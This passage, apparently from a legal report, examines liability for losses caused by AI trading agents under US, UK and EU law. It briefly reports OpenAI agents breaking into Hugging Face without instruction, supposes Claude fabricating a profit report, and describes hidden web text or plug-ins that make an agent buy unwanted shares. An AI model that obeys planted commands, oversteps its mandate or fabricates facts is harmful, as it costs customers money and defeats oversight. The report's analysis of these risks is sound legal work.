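Workday's defenders can object that an agent must be under the principal's control, and that an employer can't see how the software reaches its decisions. Chang answers that the employer keeps a right of control even if it seldom uses it, because it can reconfigure the software, overrule a decision or end the contract. The customer of a trading agent can similarly pause the agent or turn approvals on. Chang would distinguish a vendor whose software takes part in the decision from one that only supplies a tool, such as a database that doesn't score anyone. Claude took part in Inskip's decision by choosing the expiry date.

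The argument has weak points. Mobley rested on a statute that names agents, but a trading customer would have to show that the provider had agreed to act on their behalf. Anthropic would point to its terms, which said that it was neither a broker nor a registered adviser. Chang notes that labels in a contract don't settle whether someone is an agent, but an agent can limit much of what it owes by contract, so the cap might survive. The theory also helps less when a broker supplies the AI agent, because the provider would then be the broker's agent and the customer would be an outsider, again facing the economic loss rule.

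Mobley's case is still at an early stage, though it has grown. In May 2025 Lin allowed a nationwide group claim over age discrimination, and Workday said it had processed about 1.1 billion applications during the relevant period. Maatman, Brown and Underwood report in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that in June 2026 Lin also let claims under California's employment law go ahead, because Workday allegedly designs and runs its tools from the state. Anthropic and OpenAI are also based in California, so a customer elsewhere might similarly argue that the state's law on AI applies.

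### Blaming the machine

California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, added by Assembly Bill 316, took effect on 1 January 2026. It bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. If Claude bought the wrong number of Ford shares, Anthropic could not defend itself by saying that Claude had acted on its own.

The bar removes one defense, but the customer must still prove the rest of the case. It creates no duty to protect people from financial loss, so the economic loss rule still applies. The company can still argue that it could not have foreseen the harm, that something else caused it, or that another person was partly to blame. If an arbitrator put 40% of the fault on a customer who had turned approvals off, a $90 claim would fall to $54. The bar also applies to people who use AI, so a customer whose agent harmed someone else could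 not blame the agent either.

AB 316 may not change the outcome of many cases. The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis written for legislators before the vote, found no case in which a defendant had won by arguing that the AI acted on its own. Its nearest example was Air Canada's failed argument that its chatbot was responsible for its own statements. The California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet, a technology trade group, feared that the bill would keep out relevant evidence about how an AI system behaved. Legislators amended it in September 2025 to make clear that defendants could still present evidence on causation, foreseeability and other people's fault.

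In September 2026 Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer protection agency, also rejected the excuse that AI agents "break loose". Free Press Journal reports that he expected liability to fall on an agent's developers or the users who instruct it, but asked whether an innocent user should be liable for a result nobody foresaw. That question matters most to a customer whose agent misread an instruction.

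### Is a language model a product?

Under product liability, a manufacturer can owe compensation for a defective product however careful it was, so in some cases the customer would not have to prove carelessness. The American Law Institute's restatement defines a product as a physical object, and judges disagree about whether software qualifies. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), the mother of a 14-year-old who died by suicide sued the company behind the chatbot service Character.AI. A federal judge in Florida treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas it expressed. An order to buy shares is an action rather than an expression of ideas, so that reasoning might fit a trading agent better than a chatbot.

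Even if they won that point, most customers would not recover their losses. Product liability, like negligence, generally covers injury and damage to other property but not financial loss alone. In *Seely v. White Motor* (1965), a man bought a truck for his haulage business, and it bounced violently on the road. California's highest court said that strict liability for products did not extend to his lost profits. He still recovered them because the manufacturer had given a written warranty, but model providers typically sell their service without one.

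Giving an asset away, as the agent Lobstar Wilde did, might be closer to damaging property than buying a share that then falls in price. But a court could easily treat both as financial losses.

### False promises and fraud

The economic loss rule is less of a barrier to claims over false statements. A company that carelessly gives out false information to guide other people's business dealings can be liable for their financial losses if they reasonably relied on the information and were among the people the company meant to inform.

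Vague praise is not enough to support a lawsuit, as with an adviser's claims about its software. Investors accused GitLab, a software company, of overselling its AI, citing statements such as "we already have 14 AI features available to our customers." A federal court in California dismissed the case in August 2025, according to Keystone, a consultancy. The court found that the statements were either predictions or *puffery* (promotional talk that no reasonable person relies on), and that the investors had not shown that anything was false. A model provider would face more legal risk if it promised that its agent would never exceed a user's limit and the agent then did.

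Claude might also tell the customer something false, such as the wrong price for USO. The Air Canada decision suggests that a company is responsible for what its chatbot says, but the customer still has to show that relying on the answer was reasonable. Anthropic would argue that it wasn't, because it bans relying on Claude to trade securities. The customer would respond that Anthropic's marketplace includes the broker's connector.

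The liability cap does not apply to a fraud claim. The economic loss rule may not block one either, because in *Rattagan v. Uber* (2024) California's highest court held that the rule does not always bar a claim that a company hid important facts. The obstacle is intent, because Rule 10b-5, the main federal rule against securities fraud, covers only people who meant to deceive or, in most courts, were extremely reckless. Suppose Claude makes up a profit report for a small company and the customer buys the shares because of it. Nobody at Anthropic knew the report was false, so nobody there meant to deceive the customer.

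Joseph Hall, a partner at the American law firm Davis Polk, thinks AI agents could cause an enforcement problem across the securities markets. Davis Polk's *Agentic AI and securities law* summarises his 2026 series of articles as arguing that enforcement depends on "the ability to attribute conduct to human actors" and to judge their intent. If an agent that makes its own plans over a long period deceives someone, there may be no person who decided on the deception. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face without any human telling them to. In *Hugging Face Attack Is A Warning To The Securities Markets*, Hall asks what could stand in for intent if agents did something similar in the markets.

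Ayres and Balkin propose presuming that an AI program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. In *The Phantom Agent*, Gervais and Nay (2026) propose that courts weigh a set of factors to decide when to treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular legal purpose, without making the software a legal person. Under either approach, the invented profit report might count as a deliberate lie, but the customer would still need a reason to hold Anthropic responsible. The SEC can already use provisions that require only carelessness, but private investors generally can't.

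Intent is much easier to prove when people inside the company knew of a defect and hid it, as they did at AXA Rosenberg. A customer with such evidence would have an ordinary fraud case and would not need to attribute intent to software.

### Giving advice without a licence

A customer might instead argue that the model provider needed a licence. The Advisers Act covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for pay. It excludes publishers of genuine newspapers and financial publications, but National Law Review's *Navigating the Publisher's Exclusion Under the Advisers Act* (2025) describes a fine line between qualifying for that exclusion and having to register.

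The leading case is *Lowe v. SEC* (1985). Christopher Lowe kept publishing newsletters about shares after the SEC had revoked his advisory firm's registration. The Supreme Court held that the newsletters fell within the publishers' exclusion in the Investment Advisers Act because their advice was general and not tailored to any reader's portfolio. Unlike the newsletters, a model that proposes a trade based on a customer's holdings gives tailored advice.

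Automatic trading makes the exclusion harder to claim. In 2006 the SEC settled with Weiss Research, a newsletter company whose subscribers could have its recommendations traded automatically in their brokerage accounts. The SEC found that Weiss had acted as an unregistered adviser. But Weiss was in the business of picking investments, while Anthropic and OpenAI charge the same subscription whether or not a customer uses the model to invest. A company that sold an agent specifically for trading shares would have a weaker claim to the exclusion.

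A provider could also be an unregistered broker if it is in the business of carrying out securities trades for others. The provider has a better defence here, because a registered broker holds the money and executes the order, and the provider earns the same whether or not the customer trades.

In April 2026 SEC staff said when they would not object to unregistered software that helps people trade. WilmerHale's *SEC Staff Issues Broker-Dealer Registration Guidance for Certain User Interfaces* (2026) stresses that the statement covers only crypto assets that count as securities. Markets Media's *SEC Provides Safe Harbor for Digital Asset User Interfaces* (2026) reprints the full statement, which describes software that turns the user's own choice of asset, amount and price into blockchain commands. The user signs the order with a wallet that only the user controls.

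Under the SEC staff's conditions, the software may not recommend investments, route orders or hold the user's money, and it must follow objective rules that the provider discloses and outsiders can check. An agent that picks the asset would fail those conditions. Failing them does not make its provider a broker, since the staff described only when they would not intervene. The staff's statement lapses in April 2031 unless the SEC acts sooner.

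Paul Atkins, the SEC's chairman, favours clearer and lighter rules. He said in *Remarks by Chairman Atkins on AI Innovation, Capital Markets, and Regulatory Flexibility* that firms "remain responsible for the outcomes of the tools that they deploy". He also suggested new rules on who counts as a broker in blockchain trading. A broker that offers its own agent clearly deploys a tool, but it is less clear whether Anthropic does so when a customer links Claude to an account.

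Proving that a provider should have registered would not undo the trade. Section 29(b) of the Exchange Act lets a customer cancel a contract that involves a breach of the Act, a remedy called *rescission*. In *Regional Properties v. Financial and Real Estate Consulting* (1982), a federal appeals court let property developers cancel their agreements with an unregistered broker. A Claude user could cancel only the subscription, which would return $240 after a year at $20 a month. The share purchase would stand because a registered broker bought the shares from a stranger. Cancelling an advisory contract would also return only the fees, as with a robo-adviser.

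Classifying a model provider as an adviser would help the customer more than the refund would, because the provider would then owe a fiduciary duty. Courts can enforce that duty under state law even when the loss is purely financial. The SEC would also treat a liability cap like Anthropic's as suspect in a contract with a retail client.

### Feeds, plug-ins and marketplaces

Tool providers influence a trade without choosing it. Suppose a customer's $10-a-month data feed reports USO at $137.66 instead of $127.66, and the agent trades on the error. In *Daniel v. Dow Jones* (1987), a subscriber to an early computerised news service lost money after relying on a report that did not explain that its prices were in Canadian dollars. A New York court dismissed the claim because it saw no real difference between the service and a newspaper, which owes its individual readers no duty to get every fact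 right.

In *Rosenstein v. Standard & Poor's* (1993), an Illinois appeals court accepted that a firm whose business is supplying figures such as index values can be liable for carelessness. Standard & Poor's had published an index value based on a wrong share price, which cost some option holders money. The option holders still lost the case because the terms governing their options excluded the company's liability. A data company that sells to customers of trading agents can write a similar exclusion into its own terms.

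The argument in *Mobley* also fits poorly with a feed that only reports prices, since the feed takes no part in the decision. A tool that ranks shares, or tells the agent which options to buy, is closer to Workday's software, so its provider is more exposed to liability than one that sells only data.

If someone writes a plug-in to plant commands in the agent, the customer should have little trouble proving intent. That person has committed fraud, and neither the economic loss rule nor a liability cap is likely to protect them. The difficulty is finding them and any money to recover. If a criminal has taken over an honest developer's plug-in, the developer is easier to find, but the claim against them is for carelessness, and the economic loss rule is again an obstacle.

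The customer may therefore turn to whoever approved the plug-in. In *Diep v. Apple* (2024), people lost cryptocurrency after downloading a fake crypto wallet from Apple's App Store. A federal appeals court held that section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, which protects online platforms from liability for other people's content, barred claims that Apple had failed to screen the app properly. Section 230 did not bar claims based on Apple's own statements about the store's safety, but those claims failed for other reasons.

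Anthropic's marketplace of certified connectors could raise both issues. Anthropic would argue that the connector was someone else's content, and the customer would reply that Anthropic itself had described it as "certified". A broker that picks a few data packs and sells subscriptions to them inside its app looks less like an open platform, particularly if its own agent reads the packs and trades on them. According to Anthropic's prospectus, it is uncertain whether the law will regard AI systems as online platforms, so a marketplace owner cannot count on section 230 if the harm came from what an agent did with the plug-in.

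## How would a claim be decided, and how much would it recover?

A customer who blames a broker for an agent's trade will almost always take the dispute to a private arbitrator, or settle it before the arbitrator rules. Most agent accounts hold little money, so the cost and speed of arbitration can matter as much as the law.

### From complaint to award

The customer should start with a written complaint to the broker's support staff, because a complaint typed to the agent may not count. Brokers must keep written complaints and report statistics on them to FINRA. A dated complaint is also good evidence that the customer rejected the trade.

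If the broker refuses to pay, the customer can file a claim with FINRA, normally within six years. Under Robinhood's *Brokerage Application Agreement*, every new customer agrees in advance to arbitrate. Even without such a clause, FINRA's rules let a customer require a member firm to arbitrate.

According to *FINRA Arbitration In 2026 And Beyond*, a post by the law firm Shustak Reynolds & Partners, arbitrators decide claims of $50,000 or less on written submissions alone unless the customer asks for a hearing. This can be a full hearing or a "special proceeding", a shorter hearing by video or telephone without cross-examination. One arbitrator handles claims of up to $100,000, and three handle larger ones.

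The table shows results for the first nine months of 2026, from FINRA's *Dispute Resolution Services Statistics*. The times also include disputes between firms and their staff.

| How arbitrators decided | Customer claims decided | Customer won damages | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| On papers | 91 | 16 (18%) | 5.2 months |
| Special proceeding | 19 | 5 (26%) | 5.3 months |
| Regular hearing | 128 | 37 (29%) | 16.4 months |

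Customers won damages in 24% of all decided claims, down from 28% in 2025. PIABA (2026), an association of lawyers who represent investors, told FINRA that its arbitration "still overwhelmingly favors brokerage firms." The win rate is weak evidence for that, because firms tend to settle the claims they expect to lose. According to FINRA's *Resolution and Results for Customers*, about 69% of customer cases settle, and the vast majority of settlements pay the customer something. In the first nine months of 2026, arbitrators decided about 20 of every 100 customer claims that closed and awarded damages in about five.

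FINRA also counts as losses the claims that arbitrators dismissed before a hearing. Customers won 34 (42%) of the 81 claims that reached a hearing on the merits by video or in person. But a win in these figures means any award of damages, however small.

The low success rate of claims decided on written submissions should worry agent users, whose claims will mostly be small enough for that route. Weaker claims and customers without lawyers probably explain some of the gap. Agent disputes should suit a paper procedure fairly well, since the best evidence is the text of the instruction and the agent's logs. But FINRA's standard lists of documents that each side must hand over do not automatically apply to these small claims, so the customer has to know which logs exist and ask for them.

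Filing is fairly cheap. FINRA used to charge $50 to file a claim for $760 and $325 for one of $9,000, but it has since raised fees for customers, according to a PIABA statement carried by Mondo Visione. Legal help costs more. Investors' lawyers often take a share of the award, commonly about a third, and few will take a case worth a few thousand dollars. Some law schools run free clinics for small investors, and customers can also represent themselves. In a 2021 claim against Robinhood, a customer without a lawyer faced one from an outside firm, according to FINRA's record of the case.

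Some customers who win are never paid. About 37% of the money that arbitrators awarded to customers in 2024 went unpaid, according to PIABA's *Investors’ Attorneys Want $100M FINRA Fee Rebate for Unpaid Arbitration Awards*. The firms that don't pay are usually small ones that have closed. A broker the size of Robinhood would almost certainly pay, because FINRA can suspend a firm that ignores an award.

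A robo-adviser's client may have to bring a claim outside FINRA's forum, which is for brokers and does not require firms that are only investment advisers to arbitrate there. SEC staff told Congress in 2023 that about 61% of advisers with retail clients required arbitration, often before the American Arbitration Association (AAA), a private body. A lawyer who brought an AAA case against the crypto exchange Coinbase said that arbitration there costs more than at FINRA, according to InvestmentNews' *Coinbase on hook for $618,000 to investor who lost cryptocurrency after cyber-attack*. Clients with small losses may therefore have better legal rights against a robo-adviser but find them harder to use.

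### No agent case yet

By early December 2026, no claim over an AI trading agent in a brokerage account had been publicly reported. Some may have been filed, because FINRA publishes awards but not the claims or settlements behind most disputes, and its statistics have no category for AI. Claims about agents would probably appear under headings such as unauthorised trading, where cases rose from 120 in the first nine months of 2025 to 155 in the same period of 2026. Customer claims of all kinds rose 16%, and the figures don't link the increase to agents.

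There has also been little time for claims to be decided. Robinhood opened its platform to outside agents on 27 May 2026. If a customer had lost money and filed a claim that day, a paper case of average length would have ended in early November, and one with a regular hearing would end in October 2027.

The first awards may not clarify much about later claims either, because arbitrators do not have to follow earlier awards and generally explain their decisions only if both sides ask. *When AI Picks the Trades* advises firms to settle such disputes early, partly because arbitrators tend to sympathise with customers. Customer win rates at FINRA give little support to that view, but a firm may still prefer to avoid a first published award against it over its own agent.

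A court can still decide whether a dispute belongs in arbitration. On 25 November 2026 a US judge ruled that Robinhood's arbitration clause does not cover claims over sports event contracts, which pay out according to the result of a game (Tupikova 2026, *Robinhood Loses Bid to Arbitrate Sports Event Contract Suit*). The judge has not decided whether the claims have merit.

The ruling will probably not bring many agent disputes into court. Share and option trades are the ordinary business of a brokerage account, and the terms of Robinhood's employee test required arbitration for any dispute over the use of its agent. The ruling could matter if an agent trades something that a different Robinhood company sells. Robinhood's futures customers, for example, sign a separate arbitration agreement, which must be voluntary. They can petition the Commodity Futures Trading Commission instead, as Robinhood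 tells them.

### Suing as a group

Robinhood's clause allows arbitration "only on an individual basis," according to ConductAtlas, a website that tracks companies' terms. FINRA doesn't hear class actions, in which one customer sues for everyone with the same complaint, in its own forum, but it requires brokers to leave customers free to bring them in court. Robinhood's agreement therefore bars anyone from enforcing the arbitration clause against a member of a proposed class, unless the court refuses to let the class go ahead or the customer leaves it. In 2014 FINRA's board ruled that Charles Schwab had broken FINRA's rules by making customers give up class actions.

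A class action would suit a fault that hit many accounts in the same way, such as a broker's connector that sent orders twice. It would work poorly for misread instructions, because the court would have to examine each customer's wording separately. A 1998 federal law also blocks most large class actions that use state law to allege deception involving listed shares.

Class actions can take years and pay little. Robinhood agreed to pay $2 million to settle one over the prices customers received on trades between September 2016 and September 2018. According to ClaimDepot's *Robinhood $2M Order Routing Class Action Settlement* (2026), customers could claim an average of $17.60, more than seven years after the last of those trades.

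A regulator can also sometimes get customers' money back, with less effort on their part. In March 2025 FINRA ordered Robinhood to pay $3.75 million to customers, alongside $26 million in fines. But customers can't control whether a regulator acts, and it may never look at a loss that affected only one account.

### How much a loss is worth

Damages are supposed to put customers where they would have been if the firm had done its job. The simplest measure is *out-of-pocket loss*, which is what the customer paid minus what they got back and the value of what they still hold.

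When a customer complains that an account was badly managed, arbitrators may instead compare its results with those of a *well-managed portfolio* over the same period. In *Rolf v. Blyth, Eastman Dillon* (1978), a broker had kept reassuring a client while an outside adviser filled the client's account with poor shares. A federal appeals court held that the damages should start from the fall in the account's value and leave out the part that matched the market's percentage fall. In a rising market the comparison helps the customer, because a well-managed portfolio would have gained.

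If a broker wrongly sells a customer's shares, the customer needs enough money to replace them. In *Galigher v. Jones* (1889), the US Supreme Court let the customer recover the highest price the shares reached between the sale and a reasonable time after the customer learned of it. A customer who learns of the sale on Monday therefore can't claim the price the shares reach a year later.

An award can include much more than the money lost. In the Coinbase case, an arbitrator awarded a customer $618,000 after a hacker emptied an account. That included $330,000 for the missing crypto, $150,000 for the loss of the use of the money, $96,000 for lawyers and $42,000 for costs. Arbitrators can also award punitive damages, but did so in only 3% of awards between 1988 and 2025, according to JD Supra's *FINRA Seeks Feedback on Modernizing Its Arbitration Forum*.

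The customer's own conduct can reduce the award. Under the duty of *mitigation*, customers who know about a bad trade must take reasonable steps to limit the loss. A broker will argue that the customer should have noticed sooner and paused the agent. The customer can respond by citing the broker's own warnings. Robinhood, for example, tells users that AI-driven strategies may "be difficult to monitor or stop in real time."

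*Shared fault* concerns what the customer did before the loss. In most states, a customer's carelessness reduces a negligence award in proportion to their share of the fault. Arbitrators might blame a customer for turning approvals off or for typing a vague instruction. They have wide discretion and may award part of the claim without explaining how they chose the amount.

A customer who keeps quiet may lose the claim, because silence can look like ratification, which means approving a trade after the fact. Many brokerage agreements treat trade confirmations as correct unless the customer objects within a few days. In Robinhood's employee test, notices counted as received when Robinhood sent them, "whether or not you actually access it." But customers can ratify only what they know about, and a confirmation for 2,000 shares does not show that a stranger's hidden command caused the purchase.

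### One customer, three losses

In each example below, a customer starts with $20,000 in an account that an agent can trade with approvals turned off. The customer notices the loss promptly and complains in writing the same day.

- Options loss: told to "grow this steadily," the agent buys options that expire within days and loses $9,000.
- Misread sale: told to "sell 10," the agent sells all 200 of the customer's shares in a company at $50. Buying back the 190 extra shares at $54 costs the customer $760 more than the sale brought in.
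- Planted purchase: hidden text on a web page makes the agent buy 2,000 thinly traded shares at $4.00. They fall to $1.20, a loss of $5,600.

The table shows how much the customer could expect to recover from the broker or adviser if the dispute reached a decision. "Settled" means established rules determine the result without raising a new question about AI. "Prediction" means the result depends on a question no court or regulator appears to have answered.

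| Loss | Connected agent | Broker-supplied agent | Robo-adviser |
|---|---|---|---|
| Options, $9,000 | Nothing. The customer's own tool chose the trades and the broker recommended nothing. Settled. | Perhaps $4,500 to $9,000. The agent's picks were probably recommendations, and they ignored the customer's goal. Prediction. | About $9,000, adjusted for the market. The firm agreed to pursue the client's goal and did not. Settled. |
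| Misread sale, $760 | Nothing. The broker carried out an ordinary order from a connection the customer had authorised. Settled. | Nothing if the contract excludes misreadings and the exclusion holds, otherwise $760. Prediction. | $760. The firm went beyond what the client had agreed to. Settled. |
| Planted purchase, $5,600 | Probably nothing. The order looked normal, and the broker's refund promise probably excludes it. Prediction. | Perhaps half. The broker chose the agent's tools, but the customer turned approvals off. Prediction. | Probably $5,600. A careful firm would not put 40% of an account into one thinly traded share. Prediction. |

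Recovery for the options loss depends most on who supplied the agent. With a connected agent, the customer's main hope of recovering from the broker is to challenge its approval of options trading. If the broker gave that approval on the basis of answers that made no sense, as Robinhood's software once did, the customer could claim that options should never have been available. The model provider's mistake, treating short-dated options as steady growth, might be worse than the broker's, but a claim against the provider would face the economic loss rule and a liability cap of a few hundred dollars.

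With a broker-supplied agent, the two sides would dispute whether the agent's picks were recommendations. The customer's best evidence is the word "steadily", which they used to tell the broker's software what kind of risk they wanted. If a sensible mix of funds had risen 2% over the same period, the account would have reached $20,400 instead of falling to $11,000, and the customer could claim $9,400. If the mix had fallen 5%, the claim would be $8,000. The lower figure in the table is based on the assumption that arbitrators put half the blame on the customer for giving such a loose instruction with approvals off. A robo-adviser could hardly blame a client for that, since clients pay it to make such choices.

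The misread sale is the smallest loss and the easiest for the customer to prove, because the order differs from the instruction. The customer received $9,500 for the 190 extra shares and paid $10,260 to replace them, a loss of $760. If the customer had noticed the error when the price was $51 but waited until it reached $54 to buy, only $190 would be recoverable. If the price had fallen to $46, the customer could have bought the shares back for $760 less than the sale brought in and would have no loss to claim.

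A customer whose broker supplied the agent may get the $760 even if the contract is against them, because defending the claim would cost the broker more than the refund in FINRA charges and probably a lawyer's fees. Brokers likewise have little reason to fight over small errors until there are a great many of them. Clients of a robo-adviser rarely order the sale of particular shares, so the closest equivalent would be the firm's software selling $10,000 of investments after a client asked to withdraw $500.

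The outcome of a claim over the planted purchase is the hardest to predict. Hacked accounts are a partial comparison. Lawyers have filed FINRA claims for Webull customers who lost money after hackers allegedly drove up the price of penny stocks. But those customers can say that an intruder used their accounts, whereas here the customer's own agent placed the order.

In a claim against a broker that supplied the agent, the customer could also argue that the purchase was a bad recommendation, whatever caused it, because the broker's software put $8,000 of a $20,000 account into one obscure company.

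Mitigation is also less simple for a thinly traded share. Selling 2,000 shares at once could push the price down further, so a customer who sold gradually over a few days would probably have acted reasonably. A customer who kept the shares for a month hoping for a recovery would probably bear the loss from any further fall.

If approvals had been on and the customer had approved these trades, the claims over the misread sale and the planted purchase would be much weaker. The options claim against a broker that supplied the agent might get stronger, because the customer would have received a specific proposal to buy options, and a customer's agreement to a bad recommendation does not excuse the broker that made it.

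## How do the answers differ in the United Kingdom and the European Union?

A language model is not a legal person in the United Kingdom or the European Union either, so customers there also have to find a company that is liable for a bad trade. The main differences from the United States are what a broker owes a customer on an order it did not recommend, and how much it costs the customer to complain.

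### Britain's Consumer Duty

Since July 2023 the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British brokers, has required firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers. Under this *Consumer Duty*, a firm must act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial goals. More detailed rules cover product design, price, how well customers understand the products, and customer support.

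Unlike Regulation Best Interest, the Duty applies even when a broker makes no recommendation. It covers *execution-only* services, the British counterpart of self-directed accounts, so a British broker that lets customers link Claude to their accounts has to think about what will happen to those customers.

It is uncertain how much this would help a customer whose connected agent bought 200 Ford shares instead of $200 worth. The customer would say that the broker's warnings prove it foresaw misread instructions, and that it could have capped order sizes. The broker would cite the FCA's guidance, which does not hold firms responsible for inherent product risks that the customer understood and accepted. A fall in price is clearly such a risk. A misreading might be one too, but only if the broker explained it properly, which a sentence like Robinhood's "You assume all risk" hardly does.

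Carolan, a partner at the law firm Reed Smith, sees two further problems for brokers. Customers may take a broker's support for a particular AI tool as approval of it. A broker that charges for each trade also earns more from an agent that can trade around the clock, which creates a conflict of interest. Carolan expects the Duty to make supporting agents more complicated for British firms than for their American competitors.

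British firms also have less freedom to contract out of their duties. FCA rules forbid a broker to exclude its regulatory duties to a client, and under the Consumer Rights Act 2015 no business can exclude its duty to serve consumers with reasonable care and skill. A British version of Public's clause, under which the firm pays nothing for misread instructions, would probably fail if the firm had been careless, though the Act does not require a service to be free of mistakes.

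### The Ombudsman

Customers cannot sue a firm for breaching the Consumer Duty, because the FCA decided not to give them that right. They can sue over breaches of many of the FCA's more specific rules, but most would instead complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service, which Parliament set up to settle disputes between customers and financial firms.

The customer complains to the firm first. If the firm rejects the complaint or takes longer than eight weeks, the customer can go to the Ombudsman, normally within six months of the firm's final answer. An investigator proposes an outcome, and either side can ask an ombudsman for a final decision. The ombudsman decides what is fair and reasonable in all the circumstances, taking account of the law, the FCA's rules and good practice in the industry. Those rules include the Consumer Duty, even though a customer cannot sue over it. The decision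 binds the firm if the customer accepts it, and a customer who rejects it can still go to court.

The Financial Ombudsman Service is free for customers. For complaints made in the year from April 2025, an ombudsman could order a firm to pay up to £445,000, and the limit rises with inflation each April. The service also publishes its final decisions with reasons, so later customers would learn far more from its first decision about a trading agent than from an unexplained FINRA award.

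An ombudsman could still decide that a customer who turned approvals off should bear some of the loss. The service also mainly covers firms that the FCA has authorised, so a customer with a complaint against an unauthorised model provider would have to go to court.

### What the Mills Review found

The FCA's board asked Sheldon Mills, one of its executive directors, to study how AI could change retail finance by 2030. *AI and the future of retail financial services* (Mills, 2026), published on 6 July, drew on 140 written submissions and a survey of more than 5,000 people. It grades uses of AI by the role they leave to the person. The examples in the last column apply the scale to a brokerage account.

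| The person's role | What the AI does | In a brokerage account |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Helps on request | Explains what a bull call spread is |
| Collaborator | Plans and acts together with the person | Compares expiry dates while the customer refines the idea |
| Consultant | Recommends, and the person decides | Suggests which options to buy |
| Approver | Prepares actions that the person authorises | Drafts an order for the customer to submit |
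| Observer | Acts within limits set in advance | Trades overnight with approvals off |

Mills concludes that the Consumer Duty works well at the first three levels, becomes harder to apply when the person only approves, and is harder still to apply when the person only observes. The rules on who needs authorisation start to fit poorly earlier, at the consultant level, because a chatbot that recommends a share to someone based on their finances resembles a financial adviser but may not need authorisation.

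Consent is part of the difficulty. A customer who sets limits and then watches, instead of approving each order, has agreed once to what may be thousands of small decisions. Mills doubts that one-off consent is enough and warns that losses may occur before the customer is aware of them. As an alternative, Mills describes a mandate with clear limits that the customer can withdraw and the firm can check in real time. Britain has no standard form for such a mandate. If it did, the broker could see a $200 limit that the customer had given only to Claude, and would then have little excuse for filling a $2,000 order.

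Mills says less about who should pay. A diagram in the report suggests a "possible liability holder" for each way of using AI. A bank would be liable for an agent in its own app. A consumer who brought an independent agent would be liable for "routing", and the financial firm for carrying out the transaction. If the consumer used an AI company's app, that company could be liable for its part as an intermediary. Claude linked to a broker fits both of the last two descriptions, since the customer chose it and an AI company runs it. The customer would bear the loss from a misread order if Claude counted as an independent agent, but Anthropic might share it if Claude counted as an AI company's app. The diagram is illustrative and does not change the law.

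Mills predicts that firms will probably ask customers to confirm each step until somebody settles who bears a loss caused by an outside agent. Interactive Brokers' standard link already works this way. Freshfields' *From assistant to decision-maker* (2026) draws the commercial lesson that firms should sort out accountability before they offer more independent agents.

Mills argues that customers can challenge an AI's decision only if they can tell that something has gone wrong, the firm has records and can explain the outcome, and there is a clear place to complain. There is often no clear place to complain when one of the companies is not a financial firm. Only about two in five people surveyed correctly identified the protection they would have when using general AI tools for financial advice. One member of a focus group asked whether a person who lost money would be protected or whether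 "you signed this secret waiver".

### What Mills recommended, and what the FCA has done

Mills made seven recommendations, which the FCA's board is free to reject. The one that could matter most to people with connected agents is a review of the *perimeter*, the boundary around activities that need FCA authorisation. It would examine how people use general chatbots to manage their money, and when a chatbot's answers amount to regulated advice or to arranging a deal. Mills wanted the review finished within three to six months, so by early January 2027 at the latest. Mills only recommended the review, although A&O Shearman's *Report issued by the Mills Review* (2026) presents it as something the FCA "will" do. The FCA cannot change the perimeter alone, but it can clarify its guidance or ask the government for a change.

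Mills also recommended a framework for AI agents that would set out how firms identify them, what counts as a valid instruction, what records firms must keep and who is responsible under existing rules. Mills would build it into Open Finance, the FCA's project for letting people share their financial data between firms, but admits that agents may spread before that project is ready. Mills also wants the FCA to keep clarifying how the Consumer Duty and the personal accountability of senior managers apply as AI becomes more independent.

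The other four proposals concern regulators and public services. Mills wants closer coordination between authorities, a bigger role for the FCA's AI Lab in assessing models, and AI tools that could prepare decisions for the FCA's supervisors but not take them. The last is a free AI service that would give the public reliable financial guidance. A&O Shearman doubts that Mills has made the business case for it.

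The FCA says it does not plan new rules for AI and will rely on existing frameworks. In November it began to explain, in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), how those frameworks apply to agents. Albu (2026), in *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, reports that a regulated firm and its senior managers remain responsible for compliance whether the firm built its AI system or bought it. A British broker that supplied an agent therefore could not pass its regulatory duties on to the model provider.

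The FCA is less definite about connected agents. It says firms should work out how to recognise a customer's agent, what the agent is allowed to do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It also asked firms to consider what liabilities they might take on by accepting payments instructed by an agent. This suggests that a firm may bear some responsibility for such instructions, but the passage is about payments, and the FCA did not say how a loss on shares would be divided.

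The FCA also warned technology companies that calling themselves technology providers does not remove the need for authorisation. Companies whose products make investment decisions for consumers could need it, according to Business Quarter's *FCA sets expectations for agentic AI* (2026). On 30 November the regulator published examples of good and poor practice and said that agents need clear limits to protect consumers (O'Hanlon, *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI*, 2026). The FCA also plans an "Agentic Policy Sprint" with firms, policymakers and technology companies.

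Whether a model provider needs authorisation matters more in Britain than in the United States, because British customers could recover more than their subscription fees. Under the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, a customer who made an agreement with a company that lacked the required authorisation can generally get their money back, plus compensation. Section 27 can also undo a contract with an authorised firm if the customer entered it because of what an unauthorised company said or did.

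In *Adams v Options UK* (2021), an unauthorised introducer persuaded a lorry driver to move his pension and invest it in storage units. The Court of Appeal let the driver undo his contract with the authorised pension firm, even though the firm had given no advice. A Claude user might try the same argument against a broker, but would first have to show that Anthropic needed authorisation, which no British court appears to have decided. The argument could also fail if the user opened the brokerage account before asking Claude anything, and a court can enforce the contract anyway if that would be just.

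### The European ladder

MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, bases a broker's duties on the service it provides. A firm that gives advice or manages a portfolio must assess *suitability*, much as in the United States. If the firm gives no advice but the product is complex, as options are, it must assess *appropriateness* by asking what the client knows about such products. It must warn clients who seem to know too little, but they can usually go ahead anyway. For simple products such as listed shares, a firm can carry out a client's order without either check, provided the client took the initiative and the firm explains that it has not assessed the trade. Britain kept these rules after leaving the EU and added the Consumer Duty.

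A connected agent appears to belong on the two lower rungs. If Claude buys Ford shares, the broker can treat the order as execution-only. If Claude buys options, the broker must test the customer's knowledge but not Claude's. The American rules on approving customers for options have the same weakness. Even on the lowest rung, the broker must act in the customer's best interests and seek the best result when it carries out the order.

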